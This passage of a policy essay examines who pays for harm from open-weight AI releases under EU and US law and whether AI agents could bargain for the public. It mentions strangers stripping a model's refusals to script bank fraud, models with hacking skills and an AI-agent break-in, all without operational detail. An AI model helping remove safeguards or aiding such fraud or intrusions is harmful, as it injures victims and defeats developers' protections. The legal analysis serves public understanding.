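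A body of that kind would have trouble even deciding who its members were. Mozilla, for example, makes Firefox, the browser that GLM-5.3 learned to attack for about $1,000 each time, but it is also one of the most committed campaigners for open models.

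## How current law assigns the cost of a released model

Because nobody bargains for the public, the law's starting rule will usually decide who bears the harm from a released model. The European Union and the United States both make developers pay for some kinds of harm, so formally they lean towards polluter pays. But someone who loses money to a fraudster using an open-weight model will probably recover nothing from the developer in either place, which makes the rule for that harm pollutee pays in practice.

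The case of one of the 1,000 fraud victims from the earlier example shows where such a claim fails. She loses $100,000 to a caller who pretends to be from her bank. He wrote his scripts with a modified open-weight model. A stranger had removed its refusals, retrained it on recordings of bank calls and posted it online. Police find the modified model on the caller's laptop, evidence that most victims would lack. He has spent the money and nobody can identify the stranger, so she sues the original developer.

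### The European directive

In the EU she might turn to product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they took every care. The 1985 law left it unclear whether software was a product. Its replacement, the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), names software and AI systems as products and treats their developers as manufacturers. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers only products that reach the market after that date, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms, so all the open-weight models discussed so far seem to fall under the old law, including Ergo, which Amazon released eight days before the cutoff.

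Suppose instead that the model came out the following spring. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial ...". A university that posts a model for other researchers is clearly exempt. A company like Moonshot is a harder case. Under the directive, free supply can be commercial, such as when products are handed out in a sponsorship campaign. But posting open-source software in a public repository doesn't normally count as putting it on the market, and in the directive's examples of commercial supply, users pay money or hand over personal data. Jamison and Yu's evidence that developers open their models to improve the next generation would help the victim argue that the release was commercial.

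The directive's exemption is meant for software that anyone may run, copy, study and change, so a model whose licence forbids certain uses may not qualify. There is also some doubt about whether a file of weights, without the program that runs it, is software or only "information", which the directive doesn't treat as a product.

Even if she overcomes all these obstacles, her claim fails because the directive doesn't cover her kind of loss. It compensates death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any of these. A bank that refunded her couldn't recover its own loss under the directive either, because only natural persons can claim.

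If the fraud caused medically recognised damage to her psychological health, that would count as personal injury, and the developer would owe her the resulting losses, such as the cost of therapy and missed wages. It still wouldn't owe her the stolen $100,000, because the damage to her health didn't cause the theft. The same provision might help some of the women in fake sexual images, since a diagnosed illness could qualify even though a breach of privacy alone does not.

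She would then have to show that the model was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A model that writes a convincing phone script is doing what its developer built it to do. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, but the directive's explanation of that phrase mentions "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which doesn't describe fraud. If the model was defective, the fraudster's crime wouldn't reduce what the developer owed.

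Under the directive, a manufacturer is normally not liable if the defect probably arose after the product left its hands, and anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially becomes its manufacturer. But the original manufacturer loses this defence if the change was within its "control", which the directive defines to include modifications it authorises or consents to. An open licence authorises everyone to modify the model, so on a literal reading the developer could stay liable for what strangers do to its weights. A developer could try to avoid this by forbidding users to remove the safeguards, but it might then lose the open-source exemption. No court has yet ruled on either point.

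If a claim qualifies, a licence can't exclude the developer's liability to the victim, and a member state can't cap it. If the developer is outside the EU, the victim can pursue an importer or, in some circumstances, a distributor that fails to name a responsible company in the EU within a month. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reaches the market, although copies of the weights may last longer.

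### What is left of European law

The directive doesn't change national law on fault, so whether the victim is compensated may depend on where she lives. French law compensates purely financial loss caused by a defendant's fault, while the main negligence provision of German law generally doesn't. In France she would still have to prove that publishing the model was a fault and that it caused her loss.

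A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with that last step by letting courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault caused what an AI system did. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022, announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so.

The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, relies on regulators and fines and gives victims no right to damages. It exempts open-source systems from most of its rules unless they are high-risk, do something the Act prohibits, or must tell people they are dealing with AI. Developers of open general-purpose models can skip some technical documentation unless the model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce serious risks and report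 serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. A developer's breach of these rules might help a victim in court, because the product liability directive presumes a defect when a product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm in question. But victims of individual fraud may struggle to use this presumption, because the rules address large-scale risk.

### The same claim in an American court

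American law has no general statute on harm from AI, so the victim would rely on state tort law. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, the victim would have to show that the developer was negligent in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its model. Monitoring is hardly possible after an open release, so the case would rest mostly on the developer's decision to publish.

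The lawsuit would probably fail before reaching a jury. American courts generally recognise no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss, and product liability has a similar limit. The developer would also argue that a criminal's deliberate act broke the chain of causation between the release and the loss. That argument is weaker if the crime was foreseeable, and a developer that trained its model to refuse requests for scam scripts evidently foresaw that use.

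The licence would give the developer almost no protection against claims from the general public. Common open-source licences disclaim the authors' liability for any damage. A user who accepts those terms may be bound by them, but a victim who never downloaded the model has not agreed to them.

A hospital patient hurt by a defective diagnostic tool built on the same model would have a much better case, because her injury is physical. Her most obvious defendants would be the hospital and the toolmaker, which chose the model and put it to medical use. Similarly, if the developer is exempt under the EU directive, the company that builds the free model into a commercial product is liable for the model's defects.

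State laws passed since 2025 give the fraud victim little help. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, but only the state's attorney general can sue for its penalties of up to $1m per violation. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500m in annual revenue, and Fortune reported about $200m for Moonshot. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025. Another California law stops defendants from avoiding blame by arguing that an AI acted autonomously, but it wouldn't create a duty where none existed.

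### What Congress might change

On 30 September 2026 a Senate subcommittee discussed who should pay when AI agents break into computers. *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman, wanted companies held responsible for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. The next day he and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as already introduced.

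The bill described in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) would amend the main federal law against hacking. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Z.ai would struggle to deny knowing this about GLM-5.3, because it delayed releasing the weights over the model's hacking skills. It is harder to say which safeguards are reasonable when users can remove them, and a court might decide that the only reasonable one was to keep the weights closed. The bill may not cover developers of weights at all, if the "developer" of an agent is whoever builds it from the weights. In any case, the bill wouldn't help our victim, because it covers hacking and not deceptive phone calls.

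An older U.S. Senate bill, the *AI LEAD Act*, would do more for her. Hawley introduced it with the Democrat Richard Durbin in 2025, and it counts financial injury as harm. It would make developers liable for careless design, and strictly liable for a defective product that is unreasonably dangerous under foreseeable use or misuse. Developers would escape strict liability for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification", defined as a change that the developer neither authorised nor could reasonably have anticipated. But a developer that publishes weights for others to retrain has authorised their changes and could reasonably have anticipated them.

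If the bill became law, she could challenge the design itself, but she would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. For hacking, she could point to Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material. For fraud, it is hard to name an alternative, because a model uses the same skill to script a convincing fake call from a bank as to write a polite letter to a customer. She could avoid the requirement only if the court found the design "manifestly unreasonable".

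The bill includes an unusual rule that if a developer can't be made to pay, for example because it is foreign or insolvent, whoever deployed the model may have to pay instead. An American company that sold access to a Chinese open-weight model could then owe everything the Chinese developer would have owed. That would give hosts a reason to choose and monitor models carefully, but in this case the fraudster deployed the model himself.

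| Rule | Who pays | For which harms | What a victim must prove | Where the fraud claim fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability directive | Manufacturer, unless exempt | Injury, private property and data | Defect, damage and a causal link | Financial loss doesn't count |
| National fault law in the EU | Whoever was at fault | Varies by country | Fault, damage and a causal link | Financial loss in Germany, fault and cause in France |
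| American negligence law | Whoever was careless | Mainly injury and property damage | Duty, carelessness, cause and damage | No duty over financial loss |
| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Developer, sometimes deployer | Includes financial loss | Careless or defective design, and cause | Probably at the safer design |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (bill) | Developers and operators of agents | Hacking | For developers, poor safeguards and a capability they should have known about | A phone fraud isn't hacking |

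Other bills would assign the cost in different ways. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The AI Fraud Accountability Act would punish people who use AI impersonations to obtain money (WGMD, *Senators Blunt Rochester and Sheehy Introduce AI Fraud Accountability Act*). That puts the cost on the person most to blame, who is also the least likely to be able to pay. According to PYMNTS, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would leave doctors, lawyers and other professionals responsible for checking AI output, in return for disclosures from developers. Neither chamber seems to have passed any of these proposals, and the bills will lapse if Congress does not act before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

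### Proving which model did it

The example so far has assumed that the victim has the modified model as evidence, but most victims wouldn't. Suppose all 1,000 victims lost $100,000 each and fraudsters used this model in 30% of the cases, but nobody can tell which. A civil court normally asks whether a claim is more likely true than not. Each victim can show only a 30% chance, so they all lose their cases, and the developer pays nothing towards the $30m of harm that involved its model. If the share were 60% and the court accepted the statistic as proof, they would all win, and the developer would pay $100m for $60m of harm.

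A court could instead order payment in proportion to the probability, or $30m in the first case and $60m in the second. The California Supreme Court did something like this in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug during pregnancy couldn't tell which company had made the pills, so the court let them recover damages from the manufacturers according to market share. Few courts have extended the idea beyond that drug. The pills were interchangeable and sales gave a fair measure of each maker's contribution, whereas a model's downloads are a poor guide to how many of its users are criminals.

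Under the EU directive, a court must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The court can also order the developer to hand over evidence. If the developer refuses, the court must presume a defect unless the developer proves otherwise. These rules would spare a claimant having to explain how the model works internally. But they don't help her identify which model the caller used, and the developer of an open model has no record of the conversation to hand over.

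Even in the laptop case, the developer can still argue that the caller would have used another free model and taken the same $100,000. This is the marginal-risk argument again, here as the ordinary legal test of whether the harm would have happened anyway.

### Suing on behalf of everyone

Class actions and public enforcers reduce the cost of dealing with a scattered public. In an American class action for damages, one person sues for everybody in the same position, and the judgment binds everyone who doesn't opt out. Nobody has to get each member's signature, and a member can't hold out for more without leaving the class. A court must find that the questions class members share outweigh those specific to each member, so the procedure works well when a company has overcharged every customer by $10 but badly for fraud victims, who heard different lies, perhaps generated by different models.

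The public can't use the procedure to obtain a price before a release either, when any harm is still only a risk. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people can't sue for damages in federal court over a risk that never materialised.

The closest American attempt at a bargain with a dispersed public ended in the same court. In the 1990s, a group of asbestos companies negotiated a settlement with lawyers for everyone who had been exposed and hadn't yet sued, possibly millions of people. In *Amchem v. Windsor* (1997), the court refused to let the settlement proceed as a class action. People who were already ill wanted generous payments at once, while people who were still healthy needed a fund that would last, and the same representatives couldn't serve both groups. Many of those exposed might not have known it. A settlement with the future victims of an AI model would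 face the same problems, and those victims are less likely than asbestos workers to know they are at risk.

European law also allows group claims. The product liability directive lets someone act for several injured people and leaves other EU rules on representative actions in place. A group can share the cost of an expert, but claims for financial loss fail under the directive even if 1,000 of them are combined.

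Public enforcers can ask for penalties or an injunction without proving each victim's loss. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the September hearing that laws against unfair or deceptive practices might already apply to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its records of that incident. The AI LEAD Act would also let the attorneys general seek damages for individuals.

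Attorneys general can also bargain over diffuse harms on the public's behalf. In 1998, 46 American states settled with the big tobacco companies, which agreed to pay about $206bn over 25 years and to limit their advertising. That settlement came after decades of smoking deaths, but the companies could still change how they sold cigarettes. A developer cannot recall weights it has already released, so a settlement over them could promise only money and better behaviour in future.

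### Should giving a model away matter?

Most of the obstacles victims face are unrelated to whether a model is open. Scholars disagree about whether the law should add another obstacle to protect developers who give their models away.

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, thinks open-source developers shouldn't be immune from liability. He traces the assumption that they are immune to charitable immunity, an old doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits until courts discredited it. A charity must take due care like anyone else, however much good it does, and he thinks the same applies to anyone who donates a model. If anything, the comparison is too favorable to large developers, since most of them expect to profit from the models they give away.

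The usual defence of an exemption is that open developers can't supervise how others use their models. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that liability for downstream harm would therefore fall hardest on these developers and could discourage them from releasing anything. The EU gives a similar reason for its exemption, to avoid hampering research and innovation. The point about supervision is correct, but it is a weaker argument for an exemption than it seems because developers have complete control over whether to publish. The point about discouragement is stronger because releasing a model has benefits that the developer doesn't capture.

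Choi asks only for due care, which leaves room for this concern if courts count benefits to users when they judge whether a release was reasonable. A blanket exemption goes much further, because it would protect even a developer that skipped an easy precaution, such as leaving attack code out of the training data. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses a compromise in which developers earn immunity by accepting outside audits and publishing information about their systems. For open weights, the audit would have to come before the release and test how the model behaves once someone removes its refusals.

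Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous*, argues for strict liability instead. American law holds people who blast with dynamite or handle nuclear waste strictly liable because some danger remains however careful they are. He argues that advanced AI poses the same kind of risk to digital infrastructure, and that under strict liability a court wouldn't have to decide what reasonable care means for such a new technology. He concedes that the doctrine traditionally covers physical harm, so courts would have to extend it to the fraud victim's loss. Courts also tend not to apply it to activities in common use, and it would be difficult to argue that AI is not in common use.

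His proposal would make the hosting provider and the user jointly liable, and it doesn't mention the developer who released the weights. The victim could have sued a company able to pay damages if the fraudster had rented the model from a cloud provider, but he ran it on his own laptop, so she can sue only him. Duties on hosts usually have this weakness. Ohm, who also favours strict liability, would limit it to physical injury, death and damage to critical infrastructure.

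Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Untangling AI Openness* that each part of an AI system can be more or less open, including its computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts and operational records. They object to treating openness as all or nothing, which they say makes outright prohibition look like a natural option. They cite California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required safeguards and monitoring after release that no developer of published weights could provide.

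Their division is useful for liability because the parts matter at different points in a lawsuit. Open weights let anyone remove the model's refusals, but a victim needs operational records to prove anything. Open training data would let an expert check whether the developer left out dangerous material. An exemption could therefore depend on more than a licence. It could cover developers that publish their data and test results, but not those that publish only the weights, the part that adds most to the risk.

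### A government veto

Export controls let a government stop a release without court approval or compensation. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used them against two of Anthropic's closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* (Office of Rep. Lieu). *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to withdraw both models on 12 June and could restore them on 1 July.

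This works like Rule 1 with the state holding the public's right of refusal. It avoids holdout because one department decides, and free-riding because nobody has to contribute. But officials don't have to weigh a release's value to users against its harm, and their legal criteria are national security and foreign policy, not harms such as the loss of a bank customer's savings. A refusal under American law also doesn't bind Moonshot. Because there is no price, the decision doesn't show how much either side values the release.

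The June order worked because Anthropic still held the weights and could switch off access. If it had published them, people would have kept their copies. American export rules have also traditionally exempted published software and technology. A January 2025 rule controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The government announced in May 2025 that it was abandoning the rule. Under such an exemption, a developer can free its model from the controls by publishing the weights, which also makes later control impossible.

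Congress could close the gap by requiring approval before any release. A bill that Hawley introduced with Senator Richard Blumenthal in 2025 would require developers of advanced models to submit them to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment (Reason, 2025). Developers would probably challenge such a law as a restriction on speech. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but that doesn't settle whether it protects model weights, which are numbers that no human can read.

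The US government faced a similar problem with encryption. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and it soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent three years considering whether he had illegally exported a munition. When they closed the case in 1996 without charging him, anyone who wanted the program already had it.

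## Whether AI agents could bargain for the public

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal on someone's behalf with little supervision, for example by comparing offers, exchanging messages and making payments. If everyone had one, a developer could reach 10 million people without any of them having to read a letter. At five cents a person, that would cost $500,000 instead of $50m. The cost of bargaining would no longer exceed the $40m difference between the right and wrong decisions in cases A and B.

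### A negotiator for everyone

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay Seb Krier wrote in a personal capacity, gives the fullest version of this idea. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind. The essay starts with a personal agent that learns its user's circumstances and preferences and represents only her. The agent might know that her child has asthma and announce a price for driving a diesel lorry down her street. A delivery firm's agent would compare that price with the cost of a detour, while a neighbour in labour could drive through free.

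When a harm affects many people, their agents would bargain together. Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition in a nanosecond and quoting a factory one price for accepting more pollution. To deal with holdouts, he suggests a bargaining club. Each member privately enters the lowest payment she would accept, and software turns these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the other side accepts, it pays every member at the same price.

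Krier adds two charges in case people still name absurd sums. The first is a regular fee, set as a percentage of the price a person claims. It is based on economist Arnold Harberger's proposal that owners declare the value of their property and pay tax on that figure. The second charge requires any coalition that blocks a project to compensate the people who lose out as a result. Automated escrow accounts and reputation systems would enforce most deals, with courts as a fallback, and public vouchers could pay for poorer people's agents.

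For open weights, the reimbursement rule would take into account the losses of users such as the East African cassava farmers, which nobody would otherwise count. But it would also weaken the public's right to refuse a release, because the public would have to compensate users whenever it refused, much as it would have to pay for restraint under pollutee pays. Users would also have a reason to exaggerate their losses.

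### What agents make cheap and what they complicate

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. That is close to Coase's own list of what a real bargain involves. They also expect agents to make it easier to find out what people want, because users can describe their wishes in ordinary language.

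A small trial suggests that AI agents can bargain for people over household goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each, then traded their belongings without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent matched its user's taste but bought something he didn't need, a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

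Consent to a model release is much harder to price than a snowboard, because a person doesn't know how much the release will harm her. Her agent might estimate the harm better than she could, based on which bank she uses, her age and the state of her software. But if 10 million agents run on a handful of AI models, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so combining their estimates won't cancel out the errors. The agents would also have to predict what people will build from the weights next year, and some future victims won't have agents yet.

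Agents could further reduce the problem of private information if they could prove their claims. Krier mentions zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it, as a way to protect privacy. The same method might let an agent prove that its user runs vulnerable software. Like the floor numbers in the New York loft building, that proof would provide a rough measure of exposure that is hard to fake.

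Shahidi and colleagues also describe new frictions. Job applications now take so little effort that employers have been flooded with CVs, and a compensation scheme could be flooded with claims in the same way. If a developer offered $10 to everyone affected, a fraudster who invented a million residents could collect $10m. One defence is to make people prove they are unique humans, for instance with an iris scan, but this works only if nearly everyone signs up.

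Agents can also wait longer than people, because they are limited mainly by computing power, not time. In laboratory experiments, both sides bargained less aggressively when delay was costly. A developer whose model loses value every week would be negotiating with 10 million agents for whom delay costs almost nothing, which would probably make holdout worse.

The quality of the agents matters too. Anthropic secretly ran versions of its market in which some people had a stronger model, Opus, and others a weaker one, Haiku. Opus earned sellers $2.68 more per item and saved buyers $2.45, when the median price was $12. People rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) likewise found that users with less capable agents lose money to stronger ones. Studies cited in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026)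 found that language models can also give in to persistence, conceding trades where a human would hold out. A developer could reserve its best model for its own bargaining, and might even supply the models behind many of the public's agents.

### Does the pooled price make people honest?

Krier argues that his bargaining club makes honesty "the smartest move". Overstating your minimum may prevent the deal, and it doesn't increase your payment if the deal goes through, because everyone gets the same price.

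That reasoning holds when the buyer can do without some of the sellers. The charity that paid Californian farmers to flood their fields could turn down anyone who asked too much. If every chosen farmer is paid the lowest rejected offer, a farmer's own offer determines only whether he takes part, so he has no reason to inflate it. But a developer can't leave out the members of the public who ask too much, because the released model could harm them too. It needs everyone's consent, so every offer affects the price.

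Take case B, where a release costs each of 10 million people $6 and is worth $100m to the developer. Suppose the public knows only that the developer's value lies between zero and $200m, with every figure equally likely. The honest total is $60m. If the club asks for S million dollars and divides the money equally, each member's expected gain is proportional to

(S − 60)(200 − S)

This is largest when S is 130. If the club asks for $60m, the payments only cover the harm and no member gains. A member who adds $70m to her own figure raises everybody's payment by $7, including hers, and still leaves a 35% chance of a deal. The members no longer hold out against one another, but they all want the club to ask for $130m, and the developer refuses because the release is worth only $100m to it.

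The club does worse if each member receives the figure she entered. Each of N members then does best by adding 140/(N + 1) million dollars to her true minimum, if the others do the same. With 10 million members, each adds only about $14, but together they ask for just under $200m, and the chance of a deal falls to about 1 in 14 million.

Equal shares also fail if people's losses differ. Suppose half the public would lose $12 each and the other half nothing. If everyone reports honestly, the total is $60m and each person receives $6. This leaves the exposed half worse off, so any of them would rather report a loss large enough to block the deal. A fixed price that nobody's report could change would remove the reason to lie, but as in the earlier holdout example, it would have to be $12 per person, which adds up to more than the release is worth.

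In the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed a payment rule that makes honesty everyone's best strategy. It would compensate each person for her own harm and also pay her the entire $40m gain from the deal. For 10 million people, this would cost more than $400 trillion.

Krier's fee on claims doesn't solve the club's problem. If the members share the price equally, each member pays the whole fee on her own claim, but 10 million people share whatever that claim adds to the price. Any noticeable fee therefore makes claiming nothing the best choice for each member, and the public ends up consenting for free.

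If each member is instead paid the amount she claims, a fee on claims can remove the incentive to exaggerate, but it also takes back all the compensation she can expect. If everyone claims honestly, the deal has a 70% chance of going through, so claiming an extra dollar brings in 70 cents on average, and the fee must be 70% of the claim to cancel that gain. Someone who would lose $6 then pays $4.20 whether or not the release happens, which equals her expected compensation. The fee must also be very accurate. If it is one percentage point too low, a member who expects the others to be honest does best by adding $1m to her claim, and if it is one point too high, she does best by claiming nothing. To set the fee, the government would have to know how likely the developer is to accept the deal, which depends on what the release is worth to the developer.

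Harberger's original tax also let anyone buy a property at the value its owner had declared. That safeguard can't apply to a person's exposure to fraud, because the exposure can't be bought.

### Loyal agents still free-ride

Under pollutee pays, the agents would have to raise $60m in case A. Krier writes that coalitions of agents "solve the collective action problem instantly", but speed alone doesn't solve it. An agent that faithfully serves its user will keep her $6, because she is protected if other people pay.

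Software can make the all-or-nothing contract discussed earlier more credible. No human organiser would cancel it over one missing payment, but a program can cancel automatically. However, if forming a coalition takes a nanosecond, the remaining agents can form another without the person who refused. Her agent would expect this and refuse in the first place, because the threat of cancellation is weaker when the others can easily start again.

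*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models, released in 2024 and 2025, on four games in which each player gains by not cooperating. Each model was told to maximise its own points. In one game, three players could contribute to a common fund. Each point contributed returned 1.5 points to the group, but only half a point to the player who contributed it.

Without any intervention, the agents captured an average of 7% of the gain from full cooperation across the four games. An earlier paper, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), had blamed free-riding on models trained to reason step by step, but Tewolde and colleagues found that other models free-rode too. In their tests of possible remedies, the average rose to between 23% and 32% when agents saw their partners' past behaviour, to 59% when they played repeatedly with the same partners, to 70% when they could hand their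 decisions to a mediator, and to 80% when they could make binding contracts. To write a contract, each agent proposed a set of payments between players, and the group voted for one. In the common-fund game, 94% of the proposals would have made paying in at least as good as not paying, whatever the others did.

This is the best experimental support for Coasean bargaining between agents, and the researchers cite Coase as the source of the idea. But the conditions were nearly ideal. There were at most three players, they all knew the payoffs, and payments were automatic. The gains were also uneven. Under contracts, one version of Google's Gemini earned 114% of what it would have earned under full cooperation, while OpenAI's older GPT-4o earned 45%.

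In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) studied a game closer to the unequal positions of a developer and the public. Two agents traded chips that they needed to move across a coloured board. On some boards, one player could reach the goal alone while the other needed help, much as a developer with the right to release a model needs nothing from the public. The agents performed poorly on these boards, although contracts they negotiated themselves could improve on ordinary trading.

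Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the largest groups, in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked three AI models to write strategies for either a selfish user or a public-spirited one, then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever setup earned more. The agents could not communicate or sign contracts. The table shows the groups' final results on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%).

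| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster, if at least half the group pays | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

The disaster game most resembles buying restraint in case A. The agents' 23% score is slightly below the roughly 24% that a group of 64 would score if nobody ever paid. These agents lacked the contracts that helped in *CoopEval*, so the result doesn't refute Krier. But it suggests that giving everyone an agent without building the institutions around it could leave large groups no better at paying for restraint. Nobody seems to have tested binding contracts among thousands of agents that each have private information.

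### When only some developers sign

Agents might do better among a few developers than among millions of people. A result about layoffs shows how much a partial agreement could achieve. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model firms that replace workers with AI. The dismissed workers spend less, which reduces every firm's sales, but a firm that automates bears only its own share of that loss. If M of the N equal firms in a market act together to maximise their joint profit, each of them automates this fraction of its tasks:

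(s − ℓM/N) / k

Here s is the saving from automating one task, ℓ is the spending that disappears as a result, and k measures how quickly further automation gets harder. The best rate for all the firms together is (s − ℓ)/k. A coalition of M of the N firms leaves a share 1 − M/N of the harm unpriced, so only a coalition of all N firms removes the problem.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give four reasons why the full coalition won't form. Each member gains by breaking the agreement. The harm is spread over many firms, so no single negotiation seems worth having. Firms can't see how much their rivals automate, and automation is hard to undo, so punishment comes too late. They conclude that the obstacle is incentives and not transaction costs, since even costless negotiation would leave each firm's best choice unchanged. Part of this disagreement with Coase is about definitions, because he counted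 checking that people keep to a contract as a transaction cost. But their argument still weakens the case that easier communication would be enough. They also consider giving every worker an AI agent to bargain for her, and object that much of the harm falls on the owners of rival firms, who have no part in talks between a firm and its own staff.

Some of this applies to AI developers. They could check a promise not to publish weights much more easily than a promise about automation, but punishment after a release would do even less good, since a developer can't take back published weights the way a firm that automates can rehire workers.

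The formula needs more care here because the firms in the layoff model harm one another, whereas a released model mostly harms outsiders. Even a coalition of all the developers would ignore that harm unless the law made them pay for it. Suppose it did, and nine developers split every bill equally. In case A, a coalition of five would bear $56m of the $100m harm, less than the $60m the release is worth, and would let its member publish. A coalition of six would bear $67m and would withhold the model. A partial coalition can therefore reach the right decision, because a release is a yes-or-no choice and the coalition's share of the harm only has to exceed the release's value.

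It may still achieve nothing, because similar models substitute for one another. If eight of nine developers withhold their models, the formula gives an unpriced share of one ninth, but the remaining developer can still cause nearly all the harm by publishing its model.

### Choices that agents cannot make

Krier doesn't think agents can decide who should hold the right initially. He calls that a constitutional choice to be made through democratic politics, and he would start with the rights that courts have already developed. For an open-weight release, that mostly means starting with pollutee pays, because victims of fraud can rarely recover anything from the developer.

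Krier also accepts that the starting point affects the outcome, partly because of the gap between asking and paying prices. He leaves open whether agents should be designed to correct that gap or respect it. In the version of case A where the two prices were $50m and $100m, an agent built to remove the gap would have to choose one figure, and if it chose $50m, the model would be released no matter who held the right. The company that designed the agents could therefore decide whether the model was released, without a vote.

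Krier argues that someone who intends to release a pathogen "is not a market participant to be bargained with". He leaves such people to the state, along with any technology that would let one person threaten civilisation. A developer, by contrast, can be paid or charged like any other firm. But any deal would cover a single file of weights, so the public couldn't accept the everyday risk of fraud while refusing whatever help the weights might give to someone making a weapon. Before any agent quoted a price, a government would have to test the model and decide whether its release was open to negotiation.

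His examples also depend on being able to change the price. The lorry's operator pays for each trip, so residents who ask too little today can ask for more tomorrow. A developer that sells access to a model on its own computers could similarly pay each month, and the agents could adjust the price as evidence of harm came in. Once the developer has published the weights, it cannot take them back, so the agents could no longer adjust the price.
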